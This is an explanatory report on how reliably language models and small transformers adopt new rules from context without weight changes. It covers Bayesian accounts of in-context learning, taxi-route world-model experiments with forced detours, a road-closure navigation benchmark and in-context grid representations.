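# How reliably neural networks adopt new rules at test time without weight changes

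## What it means to adopt a rule without changing weights

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Test time is the period after training, when people use or evaluate the model, and in ordinary use the weights stay fixed. The model's behaviour can still change because its output also depends on the context, which is everything it receives before it answers, including instructions, examples, documents and earlier turns of a conversation. In-context learning is a change in behaviour that comes from the context alone. The term goes back to a 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues. *Nested Learning* (2025) points out that their definition covered instructions in words as well as examples,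 and applied to any network architecture.

In most card games the higher card wins, so a model trained on ordinary text will have "higher wins" as its default rule, the one it follows when the context doesn't specify a rule. If a user writes that the lower card wins in this game, the user has given the model a new rule, meaning one that the context supplies and that differs from the default or has no counterpart in training.

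If the user asks how the game works, the model can answer that the lower card wins just by copying the rule from the context. To apply the rule, it must pick the three when the user plays a three against a king, even though the context has no worked example of that pair. It must also follow the rule's consequences. A hand full of kings is now a bad hand, and the model has to account for this when asked how much to bet on it, even if the question doesn't mention the rule. Finally, the model must keep using the rule as the game continues. If it awards a trick to a king over a lower card twenty tricks later, it has gone back to the usual rule.

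In this report, rule adoption means correctly applying a new rule to cases that are not worked out in the context. Repeating the rule does not count. Carry-over means correctly using the rule's consequences in questions that do not mention the rule. Reversion means returning to the default rule while the new one still applies.

Copying an example and applying a rule often produce the same answer, so they are hard to tell apart from outside. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests which one a model does. Each prompt assigns made-up endings to four words (in one prompt "big" is "or", "one" is "um" and "many" is "nak"), shows three of the four possible combinations on nonsense words, and asks for the fourth. If "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um", then "big many wug" must become "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the nearest example gives "wug-or-um". The endings change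 with every prompt, so no fixed association from training can supply the answer. Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the copied and correct answers in 17 models. Six gave the copied answer at least 70% of the combined probability, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between. Size alone did not determine which a model did. Pythia-12B, an older open model with 12 billion weights, copied, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions.

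*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) includes a small test of whether a model can work out the consequences of a new rule. In the prompt's hypothetical, Canada and Germany switch capitals. Canada's capital is given as Berlin, and Germany's is left blank. "Ottawa" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model has to recall it from training and give it as Germany's capital, contrary to what it learned.

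### How one fixed function gives different answers

A trained network computes a function, f(context, question). The function doesn't change at test time, but the context can. In a toy version of the card game, the function picks the card with the larger value of c × rank, where the context sets c. When c = 1, the king (13) beats the three, but when c = −1, the three wins because −3 is greater than −13.

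In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, attention carries information from the context to the question. At each position in the text, an attention head computes a query vector and compares it with key vectors from the positions so far. It turns the comparisons into proportions that sum to one and mixes the corresponding value vectors in those proportions. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values are trained weights and stay fixed, but the proportions depend on the text, so information flows differently for each prompt. Yang and colleagues tested which words influenced the answer by blocking attention from the answer position to selected parts of the prompt. In models that applied the definitions, blocking the requested word ("many") changed the answer several times as much as blocking the ending of the nearest example. In the Pythia models that copied,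 blocking the nearest ending had about twice the effect of blocking the requested word.

An induction head is an attention head that completes a repeated pattern. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next. Olsson and colleagues described these heads in 2022 and suggested that they are the basis of much in-context learning. Continuing a list of solved examples looks like a looser form of the same process, though an induction head alone would only ever produce "wug-or-um".

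Task vectors are more abstract. Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) found that a network condenses a set of examples into a single internal vector that represents the task. When researchers insert this vector into a run that contains no examples, the model often still performs the task. The vector corresponds roughly to c in the toy function. According to Niu and colleagues' review, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that the heads that build these vectors develop from induction heads during training, and that they drive in-context learning more than induction heads do.

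The network can also add to its own context, because each token it writes becomes input for the next. It can write that low cards are strong, then that this hand is therefore weak, and then advise a small bet. This intermediate reasoning, written before the answer, is called a chain of thought. It lets the network apply the same fixed function to the problem several times.

### The Bayesian account

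None of these mechanisms settles when the context will prevail over the default. The standard mathematical account comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. A document usually has a hidden subject or form that runs through it, which Xie and colleagues called a concept. A network that predicts text well has to infer the concept from the opening lines and use it for the rest. On their proposal, a prompt full of examples sets off the same inference. With rules in place of concepts, the formula is:

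p(answer | question, context) = sum over rules r of p(answer | question, r) × p(r | context)

The network behaves as if it averaged the answers that each rule would give, weighting each answer by the probability of its rule r given the context, p(r | context). By Bayes' theorem, this probability is proportional to the rule's prior probability times the probability that the rule assigns to the context.

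Suppose the starting odds are 999 to 1 for "higher wins" over "lower wins", and the context is only a list of finished tricks. The records contain errors, so under each rule the card that should win is recorded as the winner with probability 0.9, and the other card with probability 0.1. A trick recorded as won by the lower card is then nine times as likely under the new rule, "lower wins", so each one multiplies the odds in favour of that rule by nine.

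| Examples | Odds, new rule to default | Probability of the new rule | Probability of answering "the lower card" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 9 to 999 | 0.9% | 11% |
| 2 | 81 to 999 | 7.5% | 16% |
| 3 | 729 to 999 | 42% | 44% |
| 4 | 6,561 to 999 | 87% | 79% |
| 5 | 59,049 to 999 | 98% | 89% |

After three examples, the default is still more probable than the new rule. A fourth raises the new rule's probability to about 87%. The switch looks sudden even though each example multiplies the odds by the same factor. An experimenter who stopped at three would wrongly conclude that the model could not pick up the rule.

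A rule stated in words enters the same formula as evidence. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the sentence "the lower card wins" is ten thousand times likelier in a text where that rule holds than in one where it does not. The sentence alone would then raise the probability of the new rule from about 0.1% to about 91%. This shows why one sentence can have as much effect as many examples, and why it might not if the surrounding text makes it look like a joke or a quotation.

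Real examples seem to count for less as they accumulate. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, wrote the odds after N examples as:

log odds of the new rule = b + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here b is the log of the prior odds, γ is the strength of an example, and α, between 0 and 1, discounts later examples. The table above uses α = 0. With the same prior and the same first example but α = 0.5, the new rule needs ten examples to become more probable than the old one. Probability plotted against N^(1 − α) traces an S-shaped curve, and Bigelow and colleagues found such curves in Llama-3.1-8B, including on a task where the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" had exchanged meanings. The fit alone would be weak evidence for the equation, because an S-curve with adjustable parameters can fit many kinds of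 data. Stronger evidence came from adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, which shifted the curve sideways, as a change in the prior would. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) extends the equation by proposing that more complex rules start from lower prior odds.

The Bayesian account describes behaviour and does not require that the network store a list of rules and multiply probabilities. Researchers who checked the arithmetic closely found that the account holds only in part. Coin flips are convenient for this check because the exact answer is known. Starting from complete uncertainty, an ideal reasoner who has seen h heads in t flips puts the chance of heads at (1 + h)/(2 + t). *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that every model it evaluated initially favoured heads, which is an odd prior but compatible with Bayes' theorem. However, a Bayesian model's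 forecast should not drift, on average, as the model extends the sequence with its own predictions, since those predictions contain no new information. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested for such drift in coin-flip sequences and found little over short runs but clear departures over longer ones.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tracked seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, through 100 flips each of several coins. The models all come from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, so the results may not carry over to newer systems. The smaller models updated too little and stayed near the middle, while the larger ones often became more certain than the evidence justified. In a second task, the models read a user's film ratings, inferred which of four types of user had produced them, and predicted the user's rating of another film.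 Larger models identified the type better, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. In terms of the formula, a model can get p(r | context) about right and still use it poorly.

### Retrieving a known task or learning a new one

The formula sums over rules, and a rule with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the evidence. Xie and colleagues' proof assumes that the concept behind the prompt belongs to the family of concepts behind the training data. If that assumption describes real models, in-context learning is a kind of lookup, in which the examples locate a task the network acquired in training and nothing new is learned. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) traces this position back to Xie and colleagues. Experiments with small transformers count against it, because after training on one class of function, the models inferred unseen functions of the same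 class from examples in the prompt.

Two studies from 2023 shaped the dispute. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used tasks simple enough that the best possible answer is known. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. A prompt shows up to 16 pairs of an input x and an output y, where y is the sum of the entries of x weighted by w, plus noise. The network then predicts y for a new x. In training, the hidden lists came from a fixed pool of M tasks. Raventós and colleagues compared the network with two ideal methods. One averages the lists in the pool, weighting each by how well it fits the examples, which is pure retrieval. The other, ridge regression, works for any w.

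With a pool of up to about 64 tasks, the network matched the retrieval method, doing very well on tasks from the pool and badly on others. With larger pools it came closer to ridge regression. Somewhere between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the effect of more training data for the same tasks reversed, from moving the network towards retrieval to moving it towards ridge regression. This happened even though the pool was still finite and pure retrieval would have scored better on the training objective. "Non-Bayesian" in the title means that the network departed from the prior its training pool implied. Ridge regression is itself Bayesian, with a prior spread over all possible tasks, and the network acted as if it had a wider prior than the pool's.

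Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested functions that were new in a stronger sense. They trained small transformers on mixtures of function families, such as straight lines and sine waves. When the prompt's examples came from either family, the network identified the family and predicted almost as well as a network trained on that family alone. When the examples came from a line and a sine wave added together in similar proportions, its predictions were erratic. It also predicted poorly on sine waves with frequencies that were very rare in training.

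These results do not conflict, because Raventós and colleagues tested new members of a task family used throughout training, while Yadlowsky and colleagues tested tasks outside every training family. "Lower card wins" is probably a new member of a familiar family, since training text contains plenty of reversed orderings. A rule that combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way may fall outside every family. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) states the general constraint that test tasks cannot be wholly unrelated to the training tasks, because no method learns everything equally well.

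Both 2023 studies used networks trained only on numbers. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu and colleagues tested models trained on ordinary text. They showed the Pythia models sequences of random tokens and tested whether the models would continue a sequence when it reappeared. Every model with at least 410 million weights copied the sequences with at least 93% accuracy, which memorisation cannot explain because no training document could have contained them. But a true symbolic procedure would copy any token equally well, and these models did worse on rarer tokens. In the 12-billion-weight model, accuracy and rarity had a correlation of about −0.76. When Niu and colleagues inserted different gaps of ten random tokens into the two occurrences of a ten-token pattern, the same model's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 70.7%. They concluded that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but still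 depends on the statistics of the training text. The newer Llama 3 models handled gaps better in the same tests.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) treats training as a Bayesian choice between strategies, with a prior that favours simpler ones, to explain why a network would settle on a general method. This would account for a threshold like the one Raventós and colleagues found, because a strategy that stores every training task becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows, while ridge regression stays the same size.

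Yang and colleagues trained small models further, mixing documents that define endings and then query them into 3% of a model's training stream. The model soon stopped copying and wrote the missing forms almost without error. In a control experiment on a smaller model, every queried combination also appeared elsewhere in the same document, on another nonsense word. The model never practised a missing combination but learned to produce them just as well, which is hard to explain by lookup alone. But five larger models trained on documents that defined and queried endings showed no general gain on other tests of combining known parts. Training on exercises that defined a label and asked for its use raised accuracy with made-up labels by 17.6 percentage points on one question-sorting dataset, but did not change performance on the endings task.

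So the question of "retrieval or learning" has no single answer for a model as a whole. Training seems to give the model a set of procedures for using context, some of which apply to a wide family of rules. Whether the model can adopt a new rule then depends on whether one of those procedures fits it.

### Where the boundary lies

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on new data. This changes the weights, so a model that follows a new rule after fine-tuning has not adopted the rule in the sense used here. Test-time training also changes the weights, by taking a few optimisation steps on the test input, or on examples that come with it, before the model answers. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) makes the same distinction and uses the term "in-context learning" only for models whose parameters do not change.

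Networks with fast weights sit closer to the line. Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, study several. Such a network keeps an internal state S and updates it as it reads, so that the state after token t depends on the previous state and the new token. In some designs the state is itself a small matrix W that maps keys to values. When a key k arrives with a value v, the delta rule corrects the matrix by the size of its error:

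new W = W + η × (v − W k) kᵀ

where η sets the size of the step. The numbers in W do change during reading, and some of these designs even go by the name of test-time training layers. But W belongs to one sequence. The trained weights, which determine how the network builds, updates and reads W, stay fixed, and on that ground these networks fall on the in-context side.

The design of a model's memory matters for rules that have to last. Kim and Kothari use the example of a key that someone puts in a pantry and later moves to a bedroom. After thousands of tokens about other things, a model with a good memory still answers "bedroom" when asked where the key is. A model with a worse memory might forget the key or answer "pantry". Similarly, when a rule changes partway through a conversation, a model can forget the rule or keep applying the old version.

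### Stated, shown and discovered rules

A model can get a rule from its context in at least three ways. A stated rule is written out, as when a user says that the lower card wins. A shown rule is one the model has to infer from examples or observations, such as a list of finished tricks with no explanation. A discovered rule is one the model has to find by acting and seeing what happens, as when it starts to play with no explanation and no record of earlier games.

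Each route tends to fail for different reasons. A stated rule needs little inference, so an error usually means that the default was too strong or that the model did not work out what the words imply. With a shown rule, there may be too little evidence, as there was after three tricks in the table. To discover a rule, the model must also gather the evidence itself, and some moves provide none. Playing a seven against a seven, for example, does not show which end of the deck is strong. A world model, which is an internal representation of an environment's states and of how actions lead from one to another, also helps with discovery, because a player with a good one can work out what a move would reveal before making it.

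Discovery also needs a harness, the software around the model that feeds it observations, manages its context and carries out its actions. If the harness drops early turns to save space, it can also drop the evidence for a new rule. The model may then go back to giving tricks to the king, even though its weights haven't changed.

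## A taxi-route model pushed off its planned route

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a transformer can find a new route after a wrong turn. They trained transformers from scratch on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, forced them to make wrong turns partway through a ride, and checked whether the ride still reached its destination. These networks have never seen ordinary text, so they are not language models in the everyday sense, but they do predict one token at a time with fixed weights, and the only sign of a wrong turn is in the context.

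### The rides

Vafa and colleagues took pickup and dropoff points from public records of New York taxi rides and represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They labeled each street with a compass direction. A ride is a sequence that starts with the origin and destination, lists one direction per street ("N NW NE E"), and ends with an arrival marker. The model has to predict each direction from everything before it, and its training data doesn't include the streets' locations.

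The records contain only the endpoints of each ride, so Vafa and colleagues constructed the routes in between and trained separate models on three sets of routes. The first set had 2.9 million rides that followed the shortest path. The second had 31 million "noisy" rides, which followed the shortest path after street lengths were changed at random to imitate traffic. The third had 91 million random walks. The shortest-path model they analysed had 89 million weights, and the other two models had 1.5 billion each.

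All three models did well on ordinary rides. They produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time for origin-destination pairs that were not in the training data, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the true shortest. Almost every next turn was legal. Vafa and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple readout of a network's internal activations, which recovered the taxi's current intersection in at least 91% of cases.

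### Why next-move accuracy misleads

Vafa and colleagues define what it would mean for a model to have learned the map by treating the city as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a finite set of states with a transition function δ. This function takes a state and a move and returns the next state, or a reject state if the move is illegal. For the taxi, a state is the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states. A model recovers the automaton if, from every state, it can generate exactly the sequences the automaton allows. Since a trained network gives every sequence some tiny probability, they count a sequence as generated only if each of its tokens has a probability above 1%.

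They prove that a model recovers the automaton if and only if its next-move predictions are perfect. But a model's predictions can be nearly perfect even when it has recovered almost nothing about the states. Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board.

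Two different boards can also allow the same moves for a long time. In one pair that Vafa and colleagues draw, four moves can be enough to tell the boards apart, but about 8.8 × 10^27 sequences of 29 moves are legal on both. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, guarantees that any two distinct states of a minimal automaton have some continuation that is valid from only one of them. That continuation may be long, so a test that checks one move at a time will usually miss the difference.

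Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole continuations. Their compression metric takes two different routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both, so a model that has recovered the map should accept the same ones after each. They sample 30 continuations from the model after the first route and check whether every token also has a probability above 1% after the second. The model fails the pair if any token in any of the 30 does not.

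The distinction metric takes routes that lead to different states and looks for the shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not the other. It has two parts:

recall = true separating continuations that the model also separates / all true separating continuations

precision = the model's separating continuations that are correct / all the model's separating continuations

The random Connect-4 player has a recall of zero, because it treats every board alike.

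| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures in the first column are rounded up, since no model was perfect. The random-walk model told different states apart almost without error but failed half the compression pairs. When Vafa and colleagues looked only one move ahead, the same model scored 100% on compression.

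Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. Their algorithm started with the real intersections and added real streets for as long as the routes allowed. When a model made an illegal move, the algorithm added whichever false street let the route continue furthest. The random-walk model's map had streets whose directions didn't match their labels and streets that would have needed flyovers. As a check, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so random errors alone did not explain the model's map.

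Language models that read their rules from the context also scored poorly on these metrics. Vafa and colleagues gave several models seating puzzles with three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of statements allowed the same arrangements, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other, and its compression score was 0.21. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current models. The result does show that a model can solve complete puzzles while handling partial ones inconsistently.

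### Forcing a detour

In the detour test, the model receives an origin and a destination and proposes its most probable next direction, one move at a time. With probability p, the experimenters replace the proposal with a legal direction. They pick this direction at random in one version of the test, and in the adversarial version they pick the legal direction that the model ranked lowest. They add the resulting move to the sequence, and the model continues from there. Every detour leaves at least one route to the destination within the 100-move limit, so a perfect navigator would always arrive.

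| Training routes | Detours | p = 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Adversarial | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

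The percentages are the share of rides that were valid, with standard errors of up to five points. For the shortest-path model, one detour seems to have been enough to ruin most rides. Its training rides average about 38 moves (120 million tokens divided by 2.9 million rides, minus three tokens per ride that are not moves). With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about 68% of 38-move rides would have no detour, which is close to the 69% the model completed. This calculation is rough because rides vary in length.

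A likely reason is that shortest paths never contain wrong turns, so a detour produces a sequence unlike anything in the training data. Random walks often turn away from the destination, so a forced detour resembles what the random-walk model was trained on. That model also had more distinct rides to learn from, which complicates the comparison with the others. Model size and the amount of training probably don't explain the gap, because the noisy shortest-path model was just as large and processed about 8.4 billion tokens, counting repeated passes through its data, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk model.

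Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. They tested two existing transformers, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Replacing 10% of moves with random legal ones cut the championship model's share of valid games from 100% to 5%, while the synthetic model's share was still 97%.

### Inside the random-walk model

Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk model was far from recovering the street map. But Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same model's internals and found a good map there.

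The model is a transformer that processes its input through a stack of 48 layers. Beckmann and colleagues computed one vector per intersection by averaging the layer 18 activations over many visits to it and subtracting the average over all intersections. To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. For 99.6% of intersections, this gave the right answer at least nine times out of ten.

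To test whether the model uses the position that can be read from its vectors, the researchers edited those vectors. They chose two intersections, X and T, each one move from the destination but requiring different moves. With the taxi at X, they subtracted X's vector at layer 11 and added T's. If the model relies on these vectors, it should make the move that is correct from T. It did so in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% with vectors for random intersections.

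The model also encodes how the intersections connect. Linear probes on its activations during a ride could predict which intersection a given move would lead to, with 89.2% accuracy at intersections left out of the probes' training. A separate signal encodes the direction of the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed it, the model still made legal moves more than 99% of the time, but its success rate for the most distant destinations fell from 94% to 23%.

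Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal moves to localisation, the model's running estimate of where the taxi is, rather than to flaws in its map. The model has more than 4,500 intersection vectors, and most of their variation fits into 244 dimensions, so the vectors overlap. Normally the vector for the true intersection is the most active. When it weakens or the noise around it grows, the vector for a different intersection can overtake it, and the model may choose a turn that would be legal there. Many of these errors do no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors. The model can then recover by using its earlier positions, which are still in the context.

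The position signal is weakest when the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination. Vafa and colleagues drew their map using rides whose start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with nine in ordinary training rides. In 5.4% of the states visited on these longer rides, the taxi had made at least 60 moves and had at least 20 still to go. Those states produced 57.4% of the illegal moves, but they make up 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides.

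Detours put the taxi in the same situation. A single forced move disturbed the position signal no more than a move the model chose. But an adversarial detour nearly always points away from the destination, and at a detour rate of 75% the forced moves produce a long, improbable route. The model then loses track of its position, even though the map in its weights is unchanged.

As a final check, Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the position signal by adding the true intersection's vector after every move. With adversarial detours at 75%, the success rate rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. (Vafa and colleagues had reported 51% for this condition, apparently from a smaller sample.) On the rides used for map drawing, the share without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. These gains support the diagnosis, but the edit isn't a practical repair, because the experimenters have to know where the taxi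 is. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed. Those failures don't show how much of the problem is localisation, because the edit acts at only one layer and may leave some of the confusion in place.

### What the reply overturns

The reply undermines the compression metric as a test of whether a model recognises that two routes end in the same place. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes. In every pair, both routes decoded to the correct shared intersection, yet 94 pairs failed the test. They then kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score fell from 0.98 when the destination was one to four moves away to 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away, even though the starting position remained readable in nearly every case. So the score mostly measured how hard the rest of the ride was. A bad model can also score well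 by making the same mistakes after both routes. Early in training, a smaller model had a compression score of 0.40 when only 1.8% of its rides in the map-drawing test stayed on real streets.

The random-walk model's garbled drawing therefore does not mean that its internal map is garbled. But the model has still not recovered the automaton by Vafa and colleagues' formal definition, which concerns the sequences a model generates, not its activations. The two groups are partly talking about different things. The activations are better evidence of what the network has learned, and the routes are better evidence of whether the taxi will arrive.

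The poor results for the other two models still hold. Only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy shortest-path model passed the test, compared with 99.6% in the random-walk model. In Beckmann and colleagues' own runs with adversarial detours at 75%, the two models completed 0.0% and 0.2% of rides, respectively. Both models choose a legal next turn almost every time on ordinary rides, so the warning about next-move accuracy still applies.

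In a separate experiment on the shortest-path model, a trained probe read the current position with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for the averaging method. But editing the position along the probe's directions changed the next move as intended in only 20.5% of scenes. Some of the position information seems to be in a form the model makes little use of. In 2026, Lepori and colleagues reported a related gap in language models that learn a representation from the context and then fail to use it.

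### Training for recovery

The map is in the weights, but the model has to work out its position from the context, so better training might help it keep track. An ordinary transformer can look back at any earlier token, so it doesn't have to maintain a compact summary of where it is. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a training task that rewards such a summary. A small extra network receives the transformer's current internal state and the next token, and predicts the transformer's next internal state. Training uses the prediction error to adjust both the extra network and the transformer. After training, the transformer can run without the extra network.

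Teoh and colleagues trained fairly small models on the random walks and tested them with random detours at 75%. Ordinary training gave 85% valid rides. Next-latent prediction gave 95%, as did multi-token prediction, in which the model learns to predict several future moves at once. Since ordinary training already beat Vafa and colleagues' 74%, part of the improvement must come from something other than the new training objectives. It may come from training on the data six times instead of once.

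Beckmann and colleagues later tested two of these models on the adversarial version, and the advantage of next-latent prediction nearly vanished. The model trained that way scored 78.5%, compared with 77.5% for the one with ordinary training. It did lose its position less often on the map-drawing rides, in 0.24% of moves compared with 0.56%.

Gains on shortest-path data have been small. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested multi-token prediction on this data and identified a side effect. For example, the training data might contain the routes A→C→E and B→D→E. Because D also leads to E, a model that learns to predict E two steps after A strengthens a link from A to D that doesn't exist. Zhong and colleagues discouraged such shortcuts by tying each long-range prediction to the internal state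 the model reaches by going through the intermediate steps. With random detours at 1% of moves, valid rides rose from 69.2% under ordinary training to 71.6% with eight-token prediction and 73.3% with the correction added. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so even the full gain is only about twice its own standard error.

The choice of training routes made a far larger difference. At a detour rate of 10%, the model trained on shortest paths completed 8% of rides, while the model trained on random walks completed all of them.

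### A detour is not a new rule

None of these experiments gives the model a new rule. A detour is a new observation about where the taxi is, but the streets are the same as in training. In the automaton, a detour changes the state but not the transition function δ. Closing a street would change δ by making legal moves along it illegal, and making a two-way street one-way would do the same for one direction.

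Vafa and colleagues' models cannot receive a rule that a street is closed, because their vocabulary consists of intersections, directions and the arrival marker. But the detour test measures an ability that a closure would also require. A taxi that avoids a closed street has to leave its planned route, and a model that cannot recover from one wrong turn is unlikely to manage that.

### Closing a street

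*UrbanGround* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing navigation in a real city. It tests image-processing language models in a walkable 3D replica of Hong Kong built from government map data. At each step the model receives a first-person view and chooses an action, such as moving, looking around or opening a map. The map marks the model's location but doesn't calculate routes. An episode lasts at most 150 steps, and human testers completed every task within that limit.

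In the road-closure task, after the model sets off, it gets a notice that part of the pedestrian route is closed. The notice appears only once, but the closed segment stays marked on the map. The closure is a stated rule that overrides what was true before. To respect it, the model only has to keep off one segment. Reaching the goal also requires carry-over, because the model has to work out how the closure affects the rest of its route.

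Ju and colleagues tested 12 models. The table gives the results for six of them, with their success on ordinary routes for comparison.

| Model | Respected the closure | Reached the goal with a closure | Long routes, no closure | Short routes, no closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.7% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 48.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.0% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 75.0% |
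| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 10.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 26.3% |

The other six models respected the closure in 13.3% to 20% of episodes and never reached the goal. All the closure figures are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 episodes per model, so small differences between them mean little.

The goal-reaching figures are almost no use for measuring replanning, because the models nearly always failed on long routes with or without a closure. Even when every street was open, they reached the end of a long route at most 5% of the time. In the long-route episodes that Ju and colleagues examined, models often lost ground they had gained or repeated a blocked movement, which is a more basic problem than failing to reroute.

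Compliance with the closures is more informative. Every model spent at least 93% of its movement time on the pedestrian network during the closure task, so the models mostly followed the usual rule about where to walk while breaking the new one. Poor navigation doesn't obviously explain this. GPT-5.6 Luna was the best of the 12 models at reaching nearby places but respected only a fifth of the closures, while Claude Opus 5 was much worse at reaching nearby places but respected nearly half.

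Even so, the compliance figures are hard to interpret without a control, because a model that got lost before reaching the closed segment would presumably count as having respected the closure. Running the same episodes without the notice would show how often the models enter the segment anyway. Using routes that the models can normally complete would make it easier to attribute a failure after the notice to the notice itself. Closures are also about the simplest traffic rule, and rules with conditions and exceptions would be harder to follow.

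A system can also get around a closed street without its neural networks replanning the route. In a simulated demonstration in *WayTrace* (2026), a walking-route robot meets a construction fence across a street it is supposed to enter. The network that plans its immediate path avoids the fence, and the robot continues along the pavement. The robot then requests a new route from a web map, which returns one around the block, and it reaches its destination.

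## A grid of words learned from a random walk

The taxi models learned Manhattan's streets during training and used the context only to keep track of the taxi. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can learn a map from its context alone. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a hidden grid and took a random walk across it, moving at each step to the word directly above, below, left or right. The model reads the words visited and has to continue the list with a neighbour of the last word. Ordinary text doesn't arrange the words this way, so the model can only learn the layout from the walk.

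### The layout in the activations

At each layer, Park and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each word over the last 50 words of the walk, giving one vector per word. They then plotted these vectors along the two directions of greatest variation. Early in the walk, the plot showed no grid. After enough context, words that were neighbours on the hidden grid were also neighbours on the plot.

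They measured the match with Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words:

E = sum over i, j of A_ij × ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average vector for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as neighbours move closer together. It would also fall if all the vectors shrank, so *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) divides it by the same sum over all pairs of words. The paper also uses distance correlation, the correlation between the distance ‖h_i − h_j‖ and the number of grid steps between the two words.

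Suppose three words, A, B and C, stand in a line and the model represents each by a single number. If the numbers are 0, 1 and 2, the squared distances between neighbours add up to 2 and those between all pairs add up to 6, so the normalised energy is 1/3. The distances also match the layout exactly, so the correlation is 1. If the numbers are 0, 2 and 1, the energy rises to 5/6 and the correlation drops to −0.5.

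In Llama-3.1-8B, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

Park and colleagues also tested the days of the week, which the model had already learned in a circular order during training. They placed the days on a ring in a different order. The two main directions in the activations kept the calendar order, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still predicted neighbours on the new ring. A new structure can therefore control the output while the default one remains more prominent in the activations.

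### Copying pairs gives the same answers

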